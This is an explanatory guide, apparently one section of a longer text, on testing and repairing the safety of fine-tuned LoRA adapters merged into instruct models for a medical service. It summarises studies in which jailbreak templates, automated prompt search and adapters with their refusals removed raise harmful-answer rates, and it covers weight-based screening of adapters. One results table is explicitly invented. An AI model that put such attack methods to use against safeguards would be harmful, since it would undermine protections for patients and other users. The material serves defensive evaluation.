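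PEFT prints a warning about rounding errors when a user merges an adapter into 4-bit layers. According to Hugging Face's *Quantization*, merging is impossible with AQLM, a format that can go down to 2 bits, and unsupported for models quantised with Intel Neural Compressor. With torchao, another quantisation library, merging works correctly only for LoRA with one 8-bit setting. Merging with other settings will probably cause an error, and if it doesn't, the results will be wrong.

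Merging can change a model's output even without 4-bit weights. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Model merging leads to different output*, a user merged a 32-bit adapter into a 16-bit model and found that only about 10% of the final activations were identical afterward. A reply called some loss of precision inevitable. Such differences may be harmless, but nobody can tell from the activations alone whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

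The safest order is usually to merge the adapter into the unquantised model, quantise the result, and test that final file. If the company needs a 4-bit model and wants to avoid merging, a reply in the vLLM forum thread *Support for Deploying 4-bit Fine-Tuned Model with LoRA on vLLM* says that vLLM can serve an adapter on top of some 4-bit models.

### A test plan

The company should compare the instruct model, the model with the unrepaired adapter, and the repaired model. It should test all three with the same prompts, system prompt, generation settings and judges. The tests should cover harmful prompts, harmless borderline prompts, the medical task and general ability.

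These invented results show why it needs all four tests.

| Model | Harmful prompts answered | Borderline prompts refused | Medical accuracy | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 5% | 8% | 70% | 68% |
| Unrepaired adapter | 20% | 5% | 78% | 67% |
| Repair A | 2% | 24% | 77% | 67% |
| Repair B | 6% | 9% | 76% | 67% |

Repair A has the better scores for harmful prompts and medical accuracy, but it refuses almost a quarter of the harmless borderline questions. For a service that patients may ask about overdoses or drug interactions, repair B is probably the better choice. The share of the adapter's benefit that a repair keeps is

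(repaired − instruct) / (unrepaired − instruct)

For repair B, this is (76 − 70) / (78 − 70) = 75%. Before testing, the company should decide how much of the benefit it is willing to lose, because it is easy to justify a favourite repair after seeing the results.

General prompt sets won't cover everything that matters for this service, so the company should write its own medical prompts, including harmful and borderline versions of similar questions. For example, it could pair a request for help secretly sedating a relative with a question about a sedative's side effects.

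The company should choose thresholds and coefficients on one group of prompts and report results on another. The second group has to be large enough to support the decision. If a model gives no harmful answers to 50 prompts, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 6%, at the 95% confidence level. With 300 prompts, the upper limit falls to about 1%. These limits apply only to prompts like those tested.

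Judges often disagree, so the company should use at least two and label about 100 replies by hand. It should check how each answer changed as well as the averages, since a repair can make some answers safe and others harmful, as NeWTral did with public adapters.

The company should repeat the tests after every change of adapter, merge or quantisation, and after changes to the system prompt or server settings. For experiments, a fixed set of perhaps 200 prompts can catch large failures, and the company can save the full evaluation for the version it intends to release. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) shows that individually safe adapters can become unsafe when combined, so the company must also test the exact combination it will run.

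### Why fixed prompts aren't enough

A model may refuse a harmful request but answer a reworded version. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, built SkillSafe-Bench to measure this difference in models with merged skills. They made 120 merged models from three instruct models, two fine-tunes, four merging methods and five merging strengths. One fine-tune was an ordinary LoRA adapter for mathematics, and the other came from a public model with its refusals removed. They later added three more instruct models.

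The researchers gave each model a fixed set of harmful prompts, then tested selected models with automated attacks. One attack searches for wording that makes the model comply, and another tries six public prompt templates. An answer counted as harmful only if two classifiers both flagged it. The table gives attack success rates for models merged with the mathematics adapter. The template results for the first two models are ranges over several merges.

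| Instruct model | Fixed prompts | Automated search | Prompt templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | 28% | 66–76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 12% | 22–24% |
| Mistral-7B | 64% | 54% | not given |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14% | not given | 70% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | near 0% | 60% |
| Phi-4-mini | 14% | 32% | 14% |

Gemma looked safest on fixed prompts, but the template attack succeeded against it 60% of the time. Llama and Qwen2.5-7B differed by four points on fixed prompts and by more than 40 points on templates. Ma and colleagues suggest that refusals often depend on the first few words of a reply, so an attack that gets past those words can make the rest harmful.

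The Phi and Gemma rows also show that testing with one kind of attack isn't enough. Ma and colleagues call Phi robust because the templates didn't raise its rate, but the automated search more than doubled it. They warn that the search transfers unevenly between model families and shouldn't be used to rank them. The search used only 50 prompts per model, so Qwen's rate of 28% has a confidence interval of 17% to 42%. An attacker with more time could do better than any of these tests.

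The adaptive tests should include the instruct model too, because the merge didn't always cause the weakness. Before any merging, the template attack already succeeded on 64% of prompts for Gemma, and the automated search raised the success rate on Qwen2.5-7B from 24% to 48%. If the medical company found the same pattern, repairing its adapter wouldn't be enough, and it would need a different instruct model or an additional defence.

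A repair can pass the fixed-prompt test and still fail under attack. Ma and colleagues merged the model without refusals into each of three instruct models, then tried removing the part of its weight change that lay in a safety subspace. On Mistral, this lowered the fixed-prompt rate from 59% to 48%, the same as the untouched instruct model, but the automated-search rate fell only from 68% to 66%. On Qwen2.5-7B, the repair lowered the fixed-prompt rate from 46% to 18% and the automated-search rate from 54% to 36%, with no loss in arithmetic.

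The judges also need checking. Merging the mathematics adapter seemed to make Qwen and Llama safer on fixed prompts, but Ma and colleagues found that this was mostly a scoring error on requests for copyrighted text. The two-classifier rule matched their hand labels on 84% of 100 replies. One of the classifiers did better alone, so adding a second judge doesn't necessarily improve accuracy.

### Screening an adapter by its weights

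Testing takes time, so it would be useful to spot a dangerous adapter from its file alone. Ma and colleagues measured how much of a weight change τ lies in their safety subspace:

overlap = ‖Pτ‖² / ‖τ‖²

P is the projector onto the subspace. For example, if the subspace is the line along (1, 0) and the weight change is (0.6, 0.8), the overlap is 0.6² = 0.36. The subspace for each instruct model came from comparing the model with a public version whose refusals had been removed. The weight changes that removed refusals had overlaps of about 0.99, while the mathematics and coding adapters had overlaps of about 0.001.

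However, the 0.99 overlap is partly circular, because the same kind of weight change was used to define the subspace. A model that had lost its refusals through ordinary training had an overlap of only 0.001, yet merging it into Qwen raised the fixed-prompt attack success rate from 20% to 47%. An ordinary Alpaca adapter also had a low overlap, 0.034, and raised the rate to 28%. A high overlap is therefore a good reason to distrust a file, but a low one doesn't show that the file is safe.

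Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, made 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and tried a broader screen. A simple classifier used summaries of the size, shape and direction of each adapter's weight changes to estimate whether the adapter came from ordinary training or from training that rewarded worse answers. Across 24 adapters, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the rate of harmful answers.

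Nearly all the estimates were close to 0 or 1, so the correlation mainly reflects a division into two groups and gives little information about how harmful an adapter is. The adapters trained to be harmful answered 26.6% of harmful prompts on average, compared with 11.2% for the ordinary ones. Those trained to be less helpful also scored close to 1, but they answered only 15.3%.

The two groups also differed in training method. All the ordinary adapters were trained on example answers, while the others in this comparison were trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The classifier may therefore have partly detected the training method instead of the danger. Some of the 24 adapters must also have been in the classifier's training data, because only 11 of the full set were held out for testing.

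The screen failed completely on adapters made by a third method, which writes a direction from the model's activity directly into the adapter. The classifier rated every one of them less suspicious than every adapter trained on preferences. The third method's adapters also made the model write nonsense, so this isn't a fair test of how the screen would handle working adapters. Paul also tested only one small model and adapters he had made himself. The medical company could use a weight screen to decide which files to examine first, but not as a substitute for testing.

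### What developers and EU law require

Developers of open models generally leave this testing to the people who adapt the models. In its 2024 model card for Llama 3.1, Meta tells developers to do safety testing and tuning for their own application before they deploy it. Meta's acceptable use policy also forbids the unlicensed practice of medicine and requires those who deploy the model to tell users about any known dangers of their system. If a company that deploys the model finds a weakness in testing that it can't repair, it must therefore tell users about it. Google's terms for Gemma 3 require anyone who distributes a modified version to mark the changed files and pass on Google's restrictions on use.

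In the European Union, a company that modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of the modified version, with duties such as documenting it and summarising its training data. The company becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original model, according to an indicative threshold in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models. The company's duties then cover only the modification.

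A LoRA adapter falls far below this threshold. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per weight for every word piece. Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion word pieces, which gives

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

The threshold is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. If the company trains its adapter with three passes over 10,000 examples of 500 word pieces each, the same formula gives 7.2 × 10¹⁷, about 1/330,000 of the threshold. Retraining the adapter with safety examples would hardly change the figure.

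Fine-tuning or repairing its adapter would therefore not make the company a model provider. It may still have duties for the service it builds, because the AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, and a service that helps diagnose or treat patients may also count as a medical device.
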